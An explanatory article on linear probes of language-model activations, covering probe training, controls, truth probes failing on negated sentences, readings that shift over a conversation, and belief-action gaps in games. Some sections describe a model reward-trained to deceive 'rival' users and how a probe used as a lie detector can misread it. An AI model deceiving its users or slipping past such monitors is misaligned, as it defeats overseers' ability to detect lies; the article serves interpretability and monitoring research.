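# Probe readings and the beliefs that govern a language model's behaviour

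## What does a probe on a language model measure?

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact from the numbers inside a language model. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples while the language model itself stays fixed, and the probe's output for a given input is the probe reading. In the 2010s, researchers used probes mostly to find out whether a network's internals carried grammatical information such as parts of speech. Probes have since become a safety tool. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) lists some of the things people now try to detect with them, including whether a statement is true, whether a response is deceptive, and whether a model with a planted backdoor is about to misbehave. People use probes for this because asking the model might not reveal any of it.

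A probe reading can differ from the model's statements or its actions. How to interpret such a difference depends on what the reading measures.

### From text to activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through several dozen layers in a typical model. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the example prompt "New Orleans is in". In each layer, an operation called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector for "in" can take up information from "New" and "Orleans", while the vector for "New" gets nothing from the words after it. A small neural network (a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP) then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's vector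 to compute a probability for every possible next token, and "Louisiana" should get a high probability. To write longer text, the model adds a likely token to the end of the input and runs again.

An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. Each layer adds to it without overwriting it:

activation after layer ℓ = activation after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output

This running total is the residual stream. In Tsatsos's models it has between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers per token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes it as a shared channel between the model's components. All later components can read what one component adds, but possibly none of them will use it, and an activation can contain information left over from earlier processing.

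A probe's reading also depends on the token position. Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread* that when a prompt presents a text and then asks a question about it, information about the text can reach the answer only through the positions after the text. A probe on the text's tokens may therefore pick up information that never reaches the point where the model produces its answer.

### Training a probe

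Tsatsos's probe for harmful requests is a typical case. The training data are 450 prompts, 250 safe and 200 unsafe, written so that alarming words occur in both groups ("How can I kill a Python process?" against "How can I kill a person?"). He runs each prompt through the model, records the activation after one chosen layer, averages it over the last eight tokens, and fits a logistic regression:

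p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, w·h is the sum of the products of matching entries, and b is an offset. Fitting means choosing w and b so that p is near 1 for unsafe prompts and near 0 for safe ones. The test uses prompts that were not used in fitting. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and p depends only on how far h lies along it, so moving h at right angles to w leaves p unchanged. The probe takes only h as input, not the prompt.

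Most researchers prefer such linear probes to more flexible ones. A flexible probe may itself compute the property from unrelated information, and Barez and colleagues point out that a sufficiently nonlinear one can even construct it from noise. However, a linear probe can miss information the model stores nonlinearly, so a low score does not prove that the information is absent.

The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose three unsafe prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two safe ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The unsafe prompt scores higher in five of the six pairs (0.4 against 0.6 is the exception), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Values well below 0.5 mean that the scores carry information but rank the cases backwards. Laubrock found this in a pilot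 test where GPT-5.4-mini rated its confidence that German chat messages came from an AI. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.20 to 0.34, depending on the prompt. AUROC also does not depend on the alarm threshold, so a probe with a good AUROC can still raise far too many alarms.

### Three readings of one fact

There are three ways to measure what a model has registered about a fact: probe readings, verbal reports and actions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) used all three in games with hidden information. In the simplest game, the model plays repeated rounds against an opponent whose fixed strategy it has to infer from past moves. The probe reading comes from a linear probe on the last prompt token, just before the model moves. The verbal report is the model's answer when asked about the opponent's strategy, given the same history. The action is the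 move itself. Probe readings were more accurate than verbal reports in four of the five inference tasks. In the fifth, guessing a secret word, the researchers had to replace the trained probe with a cruder readout, and the verbal reports were more accurate.

A model can also act against what it reports. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. They describe three cases in which the model, when asked, correctly reported that a direction was blocked but still chose to go that way. They picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often the mismatch happens.

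Getting a verbal report requires asking the model a question, which changes the prompt, so the report comes from a separate run with partly different activations. For this reason, Okcu and colleagues exclude reports when they calculate the gap between belief and action. The change of question may explain some of the difference between a probe reading and a report. Which of the three readings, if any, should be called a "belief" is a separate dispute.

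### Decodable and used

A fact is decodable if a probe can recover it from the activations. The model uses the fact if changing that information inside the model would change its behaviour. Probe accuracy measures only decodability. To learn about use, researchers have to intervene on the model while it runs, which they do in three main ways.

In steering, researchers change the activation h to h + αv, where v is a chosen vector and α sets the strength, and check whether the output changes. The vector v is often the probe's w, or the difference between the average activations of two classes of input.

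Ablation removes the component of an activation h that lies along the probe's direction w. The result, h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w, contains nothing for this probe to read. If the model then does worse at a task, the removed information contributed to its performance. If performance doesn't change, the model may still hold a second copy of the information elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues caution.

Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in the fact of interest. The researcher records an activation while the model processes the first prompt, copies it (or only its component along the probe's direction) into the run on the second prompt, and checks whether the answer moves towards the one the model gave to the first.

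A toy model with made-up numbers shows how a probe can decode a fact from a part of an activation that the model does not use. Let an activation have two coordinates, h = (h₁, h₂), and let a fact s be +1 when it holds and −1 when it does not. In the training data both coordinates always equal s. The model answers YES or NO according to its logit margin, the raw score for YES minus the raw score for NO. Here the margin is 3h₂, and nothing downstream depends on h₁. Suppose training a probe gives w = (4, 0) and b = 0.

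| Activation | How it comes about | Probe reading p | Logit margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | training input, fact holds | 0.982 | +3 | YES |
| (−1, −1) | training input, fact does not hold | 0.018 | −3 | NO |
| (−1, 1) | (1, 1) steered by −2 along h₁ | 0.018 | +3 | YES |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) with h₁ ablated | 0.5 | +3 | YES |
| (1, −1) | (1, 1) steered by −2 along h₂ | 0.982 | −3 | NO |

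The probe has an accuracy of 100% and an AUROC of 1.0 on the training distribution. Steering the model along the probe's direction moves the reading from one extreme to the other but doesn't change the model's answer at any steering strength. Steering along h₂ flips the answer without changing the reading.

Probes with weights (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2) all give w·h = 4s on every example, so they have the same error and the same AUROC, and the training data give no reason to prefer one. The usual penalty on large squared weights would favour an even split like (2, 2). Steering along (2, 2) flips the answer even though half of the probe's weight is on a coordinate with no effect, so a successful steering result does not show that every coordinate the probe reads affects the answer.

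Suppose a new kind of input produces (1, −1) without any steering, so the probe reads 0.982 and the model answers NO. This mismatch alone doesn't show that the model has the right information and answers against it. If the fact holds, that is roughly what happened, because h₁ is correct and the model didn't use it. If the fact doesn't hold, h₁ has stopped tracking it on this kind of input, so the probe is wrong and the model's answer is right.

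### What the standard controls rule out

A high probe score can mislead, and researchers have developed checks to catch this. Each deals with a particular worry.

A probe may be accurate because it has learned the task itself, rather than because the model represents the answer. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this on the language model ELMo in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can predict these tags only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the random one. For parts of speech, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP probe reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The MLP could fit nearly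 any labelling, so its accuracy on the real labels is weaker evidence about what ELMo represents.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels make the control task a fairly trivial exercise in memorisation, unlike real language. In English "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, offer a control with more structure. They trained a model on programs that move a robot around a grid, and propose comparing a probe for the robot's true intermediate positions with a probe for the positions it would have had if the commands had followed different rules. If the alternative labels are inherently no harder to learn and the probe still does better on the true ones, the difference can be attributed to the model's training. A control can also be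 designed to rule out a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a chain of reasoning will work when patched into another run. Early activations work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, so detecting position helps there too. All 50 probes at the main layers still beat the control, by 0.26 to 0.28 AUROC on average in the two models tested.

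A probe might also be only a keyword detector. To check this, researchers train a classifier on the input text alone, usually on TF-IDF features, which are word counts that give rare words more weight. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports both kinds of check for a probe that classifies emotions, where guessing gives 10.0% accuracy. With shuffled training labels the probe scored 10.6%, so the evaluation was not leaking answers. Word counts alone reached 54.6% and the best probe 63.6%, so most of the probe's accuracy could be achieved from vocabulary alone. The activations add more for sentiment. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.97 with activations and 0.83 with word counts, and attributes the difference to phrases such as "not bad", whose meaning no single word carries. Sobotka and colleagues, who studied games, trained a linear predictor on the raw game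 information in the prompt. It came close to the probe for the opponent's strategy, which is little more than a count of past moves, but stayed near chance for quantities that take real computation, such as the game's equilibrium, so the model rather than the probe had computed those.

Testing a probe on held-out types of input guards against shortcuts specific to the training examples. Tsatsos put each kind of safe prompt in the same group as its unsafe look-alikes, then trained probes on seven groups and tested them on the eighth. The probes beat the text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC. On prompts from other sources, the margin ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes had partly learned to detect the appearance of harm.

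A probe can pass all of these checks and still read something the model never uses, because the checks compare probe readings with labels and don't use the model's behaviour. The probe on h₁ would pass them too. It has no spare capacity for memorising random labels, it outperforms any text classifier if s cannot be inferred from the words, and it works on every new type of input on which h₁ still tracks s. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites examples in actual models from Ravichander and colleagues (2021), whose probes scored highly on properties that the model did not need for its task. Barez and colleagues therefore accept probe accuracy as evidence that a property is present in the activations, but not as evidence that the model uses it.

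Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, followed most of this sequence with a probe on a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. The probe estimates how much of the task remains. At the earliest layer it explained 95% of the variance, and in a separate check at that layer even flexible probes did far better on the true labels than on shuffled ones. When the researchers changed the instruction from a pear to an apple, the reading hardly changed, so the probe was probably relying on the images alone. A probe retrained at layer 10 with swapped instructions did respond to the wording, but it explained only 33% of the variance. To test steering, the researchers added a shift equivalent to a fifth of the task at the earliest layer. Probes at later layers showed no change, and the arm's movements did not become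 more like those from later in the task. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the model's progress signal is readable but not steerable. Their test supports this for the earliest layer, where the probe's reading hardly depended on the instruction. They did not report steering at layer 10, so it is still unclear whether the signal there influences the arm.

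## Do truth probes track truth, or something that usually accompanies it?

Researchers train a truth probe to separate activations on true statements from activations on false ones. But truth may go together with other properties in the training set. If the true statements are all widely believed and the false ones are not, a probe that reads "widely believed" fits the labels as well as one that reads "true". The toy model in the previous section had the same ambiguity. To find out which property a probe reads, researchers have to test it on statements that are true but not widely believed, or widely believed but false.

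### The early truth probes

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, including animals, cities and chemical elements, and ran them through OPT-6.7B, a language model from Facebook. They trained a small neural network on the model's activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth, to check that it hadn't just learned the vocabulary of the training topics. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated this with a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and got accuracies between 69% and 97%, depending on the topic and the layer.

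Burns and colleagues (2022) proposed a method that needs no labels, called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). It uses pairs made of a statement and its negation, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The probe outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each, p⁺ for the statement and p⁻ for the negation, and training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs:

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

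The consistency loss, (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)², is zero when the two outputs sum to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5. The confidence loss, min(p⁺, p⁻)², penalises this. It is 0.25 for outputs of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.16 for 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.0001 for 0.99 and 0.01. Training therefore pushes the outputs towards 0 and 1 even if the language model is uncertain. For this reason, Levinstein and Herrmann argue that CCS could at best reveal which statements a model accepts, not how confident it is.

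CCS often classified more than 80% of statements correctly and was slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. It reached only 62.1% on GPT-J, the one model in the study with the decoder-only design described in the previous section.

Marks and Tegmark (2024) presented evidence that a single direction in activation space, called a truth direction, separates true from false statements, at least simple ones such as "The city of Paris is in France." Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) report in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that Marks and Tegmark took their activations from places that influence the model's output, and that their directions carried over to new topics and sentence structures.

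### The negation test

If a probe tracks truth, adding "not" to a sentence should reverse the probe's reading. Levinstein and Herrmann tested this with sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", using probes on three late layers of LLaMA 30b. About half of the negated sentences were true, so guessing would give roughly 50% accuracy. The ranges below cover the three layers.

| Topic | Affirmative sentences | Negated sentences, affirmative training only | Negated sentences, some negations in training |
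|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

The 37% to 41% accuracy on negated facts is worse than chance. The probes were only slightly better than chance even after the researchers added both negated sentences about companies and affirmative versions of the test facts to the training data.

CCS did no better. Its loss was close to zero, but its accuracy was between 50% and 57%. In the last layer, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, so it had mostly learned to detect negation. A probe that always outputs 1 for the affirmative sentence and 0 for the negated one has a loss of exactly zero. Burns and colleagues had tried to keep probes from detecting negation by standardising the activations of the two groups separately, which should hide the grammatical difference. Levinstein and Herrmann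 did the same, but the probes still distinguished the two groups.

### Many properties fit the same labels

Levinstein and Herrmann expect that more negated sentences would produce better probes, but they think the underlying problem would remain. "True and contains no negation" is only one property that would have fitted the original labels. Others they list are "true and easily verified online", "true and commonly believed" and "accepted by the scientific community". To rule out "true and verifiable", researchers would need true sentences that nobody can verify, which they couldn't label. Errors in the labels make this worse. Azaria and Mitchell's data include the claim that humans have five senses, which is commonly believed but not clearly true. If the labels follow popular belief in such cases, a probe that tracks popular belief will score better than one that tracks truth.

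Levinstein and Herrmann make a similar argument about CCS. Let A be the claim that a statement x is both true and widely believed. The probabilities of A and not-A sum to 1, so a probe that outputs the probability of A for x and the probability of not-A for the negation of x has no consistency loss. The same argument works for any other property in place of "widely believed".

This argument is weaker than it looks, because such a probe has to treat the two sentences differently. Suppose instead that a probe outputs 1 for every sentence that is both true and widely believed, and 0 for every other sentence. When x is true but obscure, the probe outputs 0 for both x and its negation, so the consistency loss is 1. CCS can therefore reject this property if the data contain obscure truths. But it can't reject "most people believe this" on topics where most people have an opinion, because most people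 then believe either x or its negation.

The argument shows that a probe can fit its training data well without tracking truth. The property it picks up depends on what is easy to read from the activations, and has to be determined by testing.

### Later work on negation

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure on negated sentences with two directions. The general truth direction points from false to true for all sentences, while the polarity-sensitive direction does so for affirmative sentences but points from true to false for negated ones. If a probe gives weight a to the general direction and b to the polarity-sensitive one, its score is (a + b)s on affirmative sentences and (a − b)s on negated ones, where s is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one. When b is larger than a, the probe is perfect on affirmative sentences but ranks negated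 ones backwards. Training on affirmative sentences alone doesn't penalise a large b, but training on a mixture of affirmative and negated sentences does.

Levinstein and Herrmann had included some negated sentences in training without much success. In their test on scientific facts, however, only 550 of about 16,600 training sentences (3%) were negated, which may have been too few.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attributed the failure to the language model. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative sentences and tested them on negated versions of those sentences, across six topics. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B, passed on four for Llama-3.1-8B, and passed on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. However, any AUROC above 0.5 counted as a pass, so a probe could pass while barely better than guessing.

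How well a probe generalises also depends on the layer it reads. Poulis and colleagues probed all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe trained on affirmative sentences about cities was almost perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, but it generalised well in the middle layers. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance in the activations, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. In later layers, the general direction explained the larger share.

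Bao and colleagues tested this model at layer 13, close to the crossover, so a probe at a later layer might have succeeded on more topics. Levinstein and Herrmann probed the last few layers of their model, so probing too early can't explain their results. But their model was older, which fits Bao and colleagues' explanation.

Probes can therefore handle negation in simple factual sentences, given a suitable model and layer. They are less reliable when the model has to compute the answer. When statements involved arithmetic, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", or counting how many cities in a list are in a given country, Poulis and colleagues could decode truth well only in later layers.

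### Readings that invert during a conversation

A truth probe can also give different readings for the same sentence depending on the text before it. Poulis and colleagues found that an instruction to assess correctness changes the truth direction, and Schouten and colleagues (2025) found that a preceding premise can shift the reading. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied longer contexts, mainly with the model Gemma 3 27B. They asked yes/no questions with known answers, supplied both "Yes" and "No" as the model's reply in turn, and recorded the activation at that word. This gave them a reading for each reply, whichever one the model would have chosen. They then trained a linear probe to separate factual from non-factual replies.

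The first version of the probe was trained on questions with no preceding text. When a short exchange before the question declared it "opposite day" and showed the model giving wrong answers, the probe scored wrong answers as factual. It may have been detecting which answer the model was supposed to give rather than which answer was true. The researchers therefore added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data, with answers still labelled by whether they were factually correct, and used the retrained probe from then on.

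They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. In one, from earlier research, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. At each turn, the researchers subtracted the probe's score for the non-factual answer from its score for the factual one, and summed the differences over a set of questions. The total stayed positive for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, but in both conversations it became negative for questions tied to the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences).

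The model's answers changed in the same way. After either conversation, it still answered 95% of the general factual questions correctly. Its accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions and from 86.4% to 36.4% on the consciousness questions. The chakra result is easier to interpret, because people disagree about what counts as a correct answer on machine consciousness. The probe's readings moved away from the facts together with the model's answers, so the probe didn't reveal correct information behind the wrong answers.

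Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role and that its underlying knowledge has not changed. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the probe readings flipped back and forth with the side the model was taking. Science-fiction stories had a much weaker effect on the readings. After one more exchange in which the model criticised its own chakra answers, the readings moved partway back.

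These results come from only a few conversations, and the researchers recorded the activations after the model answered, so the readings can't show what caused the answer. In a separate test, they steered the model just before it answered. On the chakra questions, the same intervention pushed it towards "yes" in an empty context and towards "no" after the chakra conversation. On the consciousness questions, the intervention had a similar effect in both contexts.

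The opposite-day training ruled out one property the probe might track instead of truth, but left others. On opposite day, the user has openly asked for wrong answers, whereas in the chakra conversation the character presents them as true. A probe that tracks what is true according to the character the model is playing could fit both the ordinary and the opposite-day examples and still invert during the chakra conversation.

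### Perfect aliasing

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studies a case where a probe might track the answer the task calls for instead of the truth. The model plays a game in which the system prompt gives it a secret bit, 0 or 1. It should tell the true bit to a user who claims to be an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change from trial to trial, so the letter alone doesn't reveal the bit.

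On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so training a probe on these trials to predict the true bit is the same as training it to predict the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the true bit and the prescribed answer sum to 1.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it answered falsely on every rival trial. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally trials then had an average AUROC on rival trials of 0.006 for the true bit and 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit could still be read from them. Someone using only the first probe as a lie detector might miss this and conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth or had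 stopped representing it.

This mixed-trained probe can't be relying only on the prescribed answer and the user's role. The true bit equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals, and no linear combination of answer and role follows that pattern.

The mixed-trained probe had about 700 training examples and the ally-trained one about 350, so part of the improvement may come from the extra data. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be reading a leftover copy of it. To test this, Jayabahu made the model infer the bit by comparing two quantities. In Gemma-2-9B, a mixed-trained probe then stayed at chance through layer 16 before rising to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. But no model deceived rivals reliably in this version, so it does not reproduce the main result. Mixed training also needs labelled examples of deception, and people monitoring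 a model may have none if they have not yet caught it deceiving them.

In the steering tests, the mixed-trained probe, which was the better truth probe, had less influence on behaviour. Jayabahu added its direction to the reward-trained Gemma's activations at layer 32, and at most 2 of 1,000 false answers became truthful, even when the added vector was 1.35 times as long as a typical activation. He also tested a Gemma that deceived rivals because its prompt told it to. On rival trials where the true bit was 1, the rate of truthful answers ranged from 37% to 52% across steering strengths with the mixed-trained direction, and from 16% to 93% with the ally-trained one. But in Qwen2.5-14B, a stronger push along the mixed-trained direction raised this rate to 57%.

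None of these tests shows whether the model uses the true bit represented along either direction. The steering added the same vector on every trial, so it may only have made the answer "1" more likely. Ablation hardly changed the model's behaviour, but a newly trained probe could still recover the bit, so the ablation had not removed the information.

### Training data or changed activations?

A probe's reading depends on its weights and on the activation. If researchers retrain the probe for each condition, a change in the reading could come from either, but if they keep the weights fixed, it must come from the activations. Jayabahu compared retrained and fixed probes on 14 prompts that told Llama-3.1-8B, in different words, how to treat rivals. Probes retrained on each prompt's ally trials had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on its rival trials, while a single probe trained on a reference prompt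 ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. On the prompt with the largest gap, both probes were perfect on ally trials, but on the same rival trials the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986. Most of the apparent differences between prompts therefore came from retraining.

A fixed probe can also fail. Jayabahu trained a probe on stated bits, and its score fell to 0.282 when the reward-trained Gemma had to infer the bit, while a retrained probe scored 1.000.

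Perfect aliasing comes from the training data, since a probe trained on different examples recovers the true bit from the same activations. The training data also causes the negation failure when the model has a clear general truth direction. That direction is still weak in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, so adding negated sentences to the training data would probably help less there. When CCS detects negation instead of truth, the cause is its loss, which a negation detector satisfies perfectly.

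In the conversation study, the probe stayed fixed while the activations changed. The probe's training data may still have contributed to the result. Lampinen and colleagues did not test this by training a probe on correctly labelled chakra or consciousness questions asked inside such conversations. If such a probe worked on new conversations, the facts would still be decodable, and the original probe would have been tracking something narrower, such as truth within the current role. If it failed despite enough varied training examples, that would suggest the model no longer represents the facts in a form a linear probe can read.

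## Can a probe read information that the model does not act on?

The toy model in the first section contained a fact that a probe could decode but the model did not use. To find such a case in a real model, researchers need to know what the model would have done if it had used the fact. Games are useful for this because, when researchers know the rules and payoffs, they can calculate the best action given the decoded information and compare it with the model's choice.

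### Three games with hidden information

Sobotka and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In their matrix games, the model and an opponent choose action A or B at the same time, and a table in the prompt gives the points for each combination. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability, which the model must infer from up to 30 earlier rounds. In the poker game, three players each hold one card from a deck numbered 1 to 20, and the model must infer an opponent's card from the betting. In The Chameleon, three of the four players know a secret word, and the fourth, the chameleon, does not. Everyone gives a one-word clue. The chameleon tries to work out the word while the others try to identify the chameleon.

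The probe readings were usually more accurate than the verbal reports, even when the researchers rewrote the matrix games as business decisions by a chief executive.

The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because a matrix-game probe was trained on about 2,600 games labelled with the correct answers, while the model got no such examples before it had to give its estimate. The probe could therefore learn which strategies are common. Suppose the opponent has played one round and chose A. The observed frequency of A is 100%, but the researchers drew each opponent's probability of playing A evenly between 0 and 1, so opponents who start with A play it 67% of the time on average. A model that reports the observed frequency will do worse than a probe that has learned this average.

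The probe readings also had flaws. In one version of the game, the prompt described two possible opponents, the first playing A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63. Each A should multiply the odds in favour of the first opponent by 0.28/0.63, or 4/9, and each B should multiply them by 0.72/0.37, or about 1.9. Sobotka and colleagues compared these ideal changes with the actual changes in the probe's odds, on a logarithmic scale. By round 10, the correlation between the two had fallen to less than half its initial value. In Llama, the readings also began to change too little after each new action.

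### What the decoded information was worth

The best response to a belief is the action with the highest expected payoff if the belief is correct. One of the example prompts in the paper gives the model these payoffs:

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Model plays A | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| Model plays B | 8.5 | 4.2 |

Suppose the probe reads that the opponent plays A with probability 0.3. The expected payoffs are:

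A: 0.3 × 3.7 + 0.7 × 9.1 = 7.48

B: 0.3 × 8.5 + 0.7 × 4.2 = 5.49

The best response is A for any probability below about 0.505, so the probe doesn't have to be very precise. If the model plays A with probability 0.6, its expected payoff is 0.6 × 7.48 + 0.4 × 5.49 = 6.68, which is 0.80 less than it would get by always playing A.

Sobotka and colleagues used the opponent's true strategy to calculate what each choice would earn in 1,000 matrix games. Best-responding to the decoded belief would have raised the expected payoff in about 95% of games. For Llama, it would have achieved 96.2% of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the opponent's strategy.

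A model counts as having something to gain whenever it gives any probability to the worse action, so the 95% figure does not mean that the models chose the wrong action in 95% of games. In the example, even a model that played A with probability 0.99 would have 0.02 points to gain. The size of the shortfall is more informative. Llama's play covered 34.4% of the distance between random and optimal play. With two actions, a player who picks the better one with probability p covers 2p − 1 of that distance, so Llama picked the better action about 67% of the time, if games are weighted by how much was at stake.

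Some of the shortfall has nothing to do with the opponent. In another of the paper's example prompts, B gives the model 9.6 or 7.9 points and A gives it 4.2 or 4.4, so B is better whatever the opponent does. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, so one action should be better in this way in about half of the games. A model that chooses badly in these games has failed to compare the payoffs, whatever it believes about the opponent. Llama also preferred the letter A. It often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best response, but gave B a much lower probability when B was. It still preferred A when the researchers listed B first.

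### Does the decoded belief influence play?

To test this, the researchers steered each model along the probe's direction, towards a different opponent strategy. They checked whether the model's action probabilities moved closer to those it produced when the opponent really played that way. This happened in around 70% of trials in the matrix games, where chance is 50%, and in about 50% of trials for gpt-oss in poker. Steering also performed at chance in The Chameleon, but there the researchers had no trained probe for the secret word and used the model's word embeddings instead.

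Sobotka and colleagues trained probes at different layers and found that they could usually still decode the opponent's type in the late layers, so the information had not disappeared before the model chose. In Llama, the type suddenly became easier to decode around layer 30, and the model's next action became easier to predict in layers 35 to 40. This order is consistent with the model inferring the type before choosing, but it doesn't show that the choice depended on the type.

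The researchers also wrote the decoded belief into the prompt. This changed the models' action probabilities considerably but didn't consistently raise their payoffs. If the only problem had been that the belief failed to reach the components that choose the action, stating it in the prompt should have helped more. The models probably also had trouble inferring the best action from a given belief.

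A newer model did better at this step in simple games. Sobotka and colleagues couldn't access the activations of GPT-5.4 mini, so they compared its play with its verbal reports. Playing the best response to those reports would have raised its payoff in 8.5% of games with two actions and 28.1% of games with three.

### Good play when the opponent's type is hard to decode

In a further experiment, Sobotka and colleagues used two types of opponent and varied how many steps the model needed to infer which type it faced. In the one-hop condition, the prompt stated each type's strategy. In the two-hop condition, each type had one strategy for red rounds and another for blue rounds. In the three-hop condition, the prompt gave a payoff table for each type but no strategies. The model had to work out each table's equilibrium strategy, which is the mix of A and B that a player has no reason to change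 if the other player also plays their equilibrium mix. It then had to decide which of the two strategies the opponent's past actions resembled more.

With one hop, probes on the larger models identified the type with over 75% accuracy. With two hops, accuracy fell below 65%, and with three it stayed there or fell further, in some cases almost to chance.

The models' play didn't follow the same pattern. Sobotka and colleagues measured how often each model chose the best response to the opponent's true type, this time with payoffs in every prompt. The rate fell from one hop to two, but at three hops it rose to 94% for Llama and 86% for Qwen3, even though the type was least decodable there. They suggest that the models may have chosen directly from the payoffs and the opponent's past actions, without working out the type.

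The payoff table above shows how this could work. It belongs to the first of two types in a three-hop prompt. Under the second type's table, A is the best response as long as the opponent plays A less than 70% of the time. If the opponent plays A in 40% of rounds, the model should therefore choose A under either table. The type changes the best response only if the opponent plays A between about 50% and 70% of the time.

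The same example makes the 94% hard to interpret. The games are zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss. The opponent's mixed equilibrium strategy here is to play A with probability 0.505 for the first type and 0.70 for the second. If the opponent follows it exactly, both actions give the model the same expected payoff. Sobotka and colleagues do not explain how they scored such ties, so a high rate of best responses may not mean that the models played well.

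### The belief-action gap in a grid world

The prompt in the games included an instruction to maximise points, so the value of each outcome was known. Okcu and colleagues instead used gpt-oss-20b's actions to estimate what it valued. They analysed 3,194 decisions on a 9 × 9 grid in which the model had to collect a key and go through a locked door to reach a goal. At every step, the prompt showed the whole grid and whether the model had the key.

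Their measure combines two estimates. Probes for the model's position, the key and the door give q(s), a probability for each possible state s of the game. A value function g(s) estimates how much the model values being in state s. The researchers fitted g by inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for values that make the observed actions likely if the model tends to move towards states it values more. Let T(s, a) be the state that follows when the model takes action a in state s, and let E be the average over states, weighted by q. For the chosen action a, the belief-action gap R and the value of perfect information I are:

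R = max over a′ of E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))]

I = E[max over a′ of g(T(s, a′))] − max over a′ of E[g(T(s, a′))]

R is the expected value the model loses by not choosing the best single action given the decoded belief. I is the additional value it could expect if it learned the true state before choosing. Okcu and colleagues give an invented example in which the model chooses RIGHT, with an expected value of 2.47. The best single action is UP, at 3.95, so R is 3.95 − 2.47 = 1.48. A player who learned the state first could expect 5.34, so I is 5.34 − 3.95 = 1.39.

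The researchers compared the action the model gave when forced to answer immediately with the action it gave after reasoning. They read the activations just before each answer. The two position figures are for states that were not in the probes' training data.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information I | 0.214 | 0.314 |
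| Uncertainty of the decoded state (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |
| Exact position decoded | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Position decoded to within one step | 95.5% | 60.8% |

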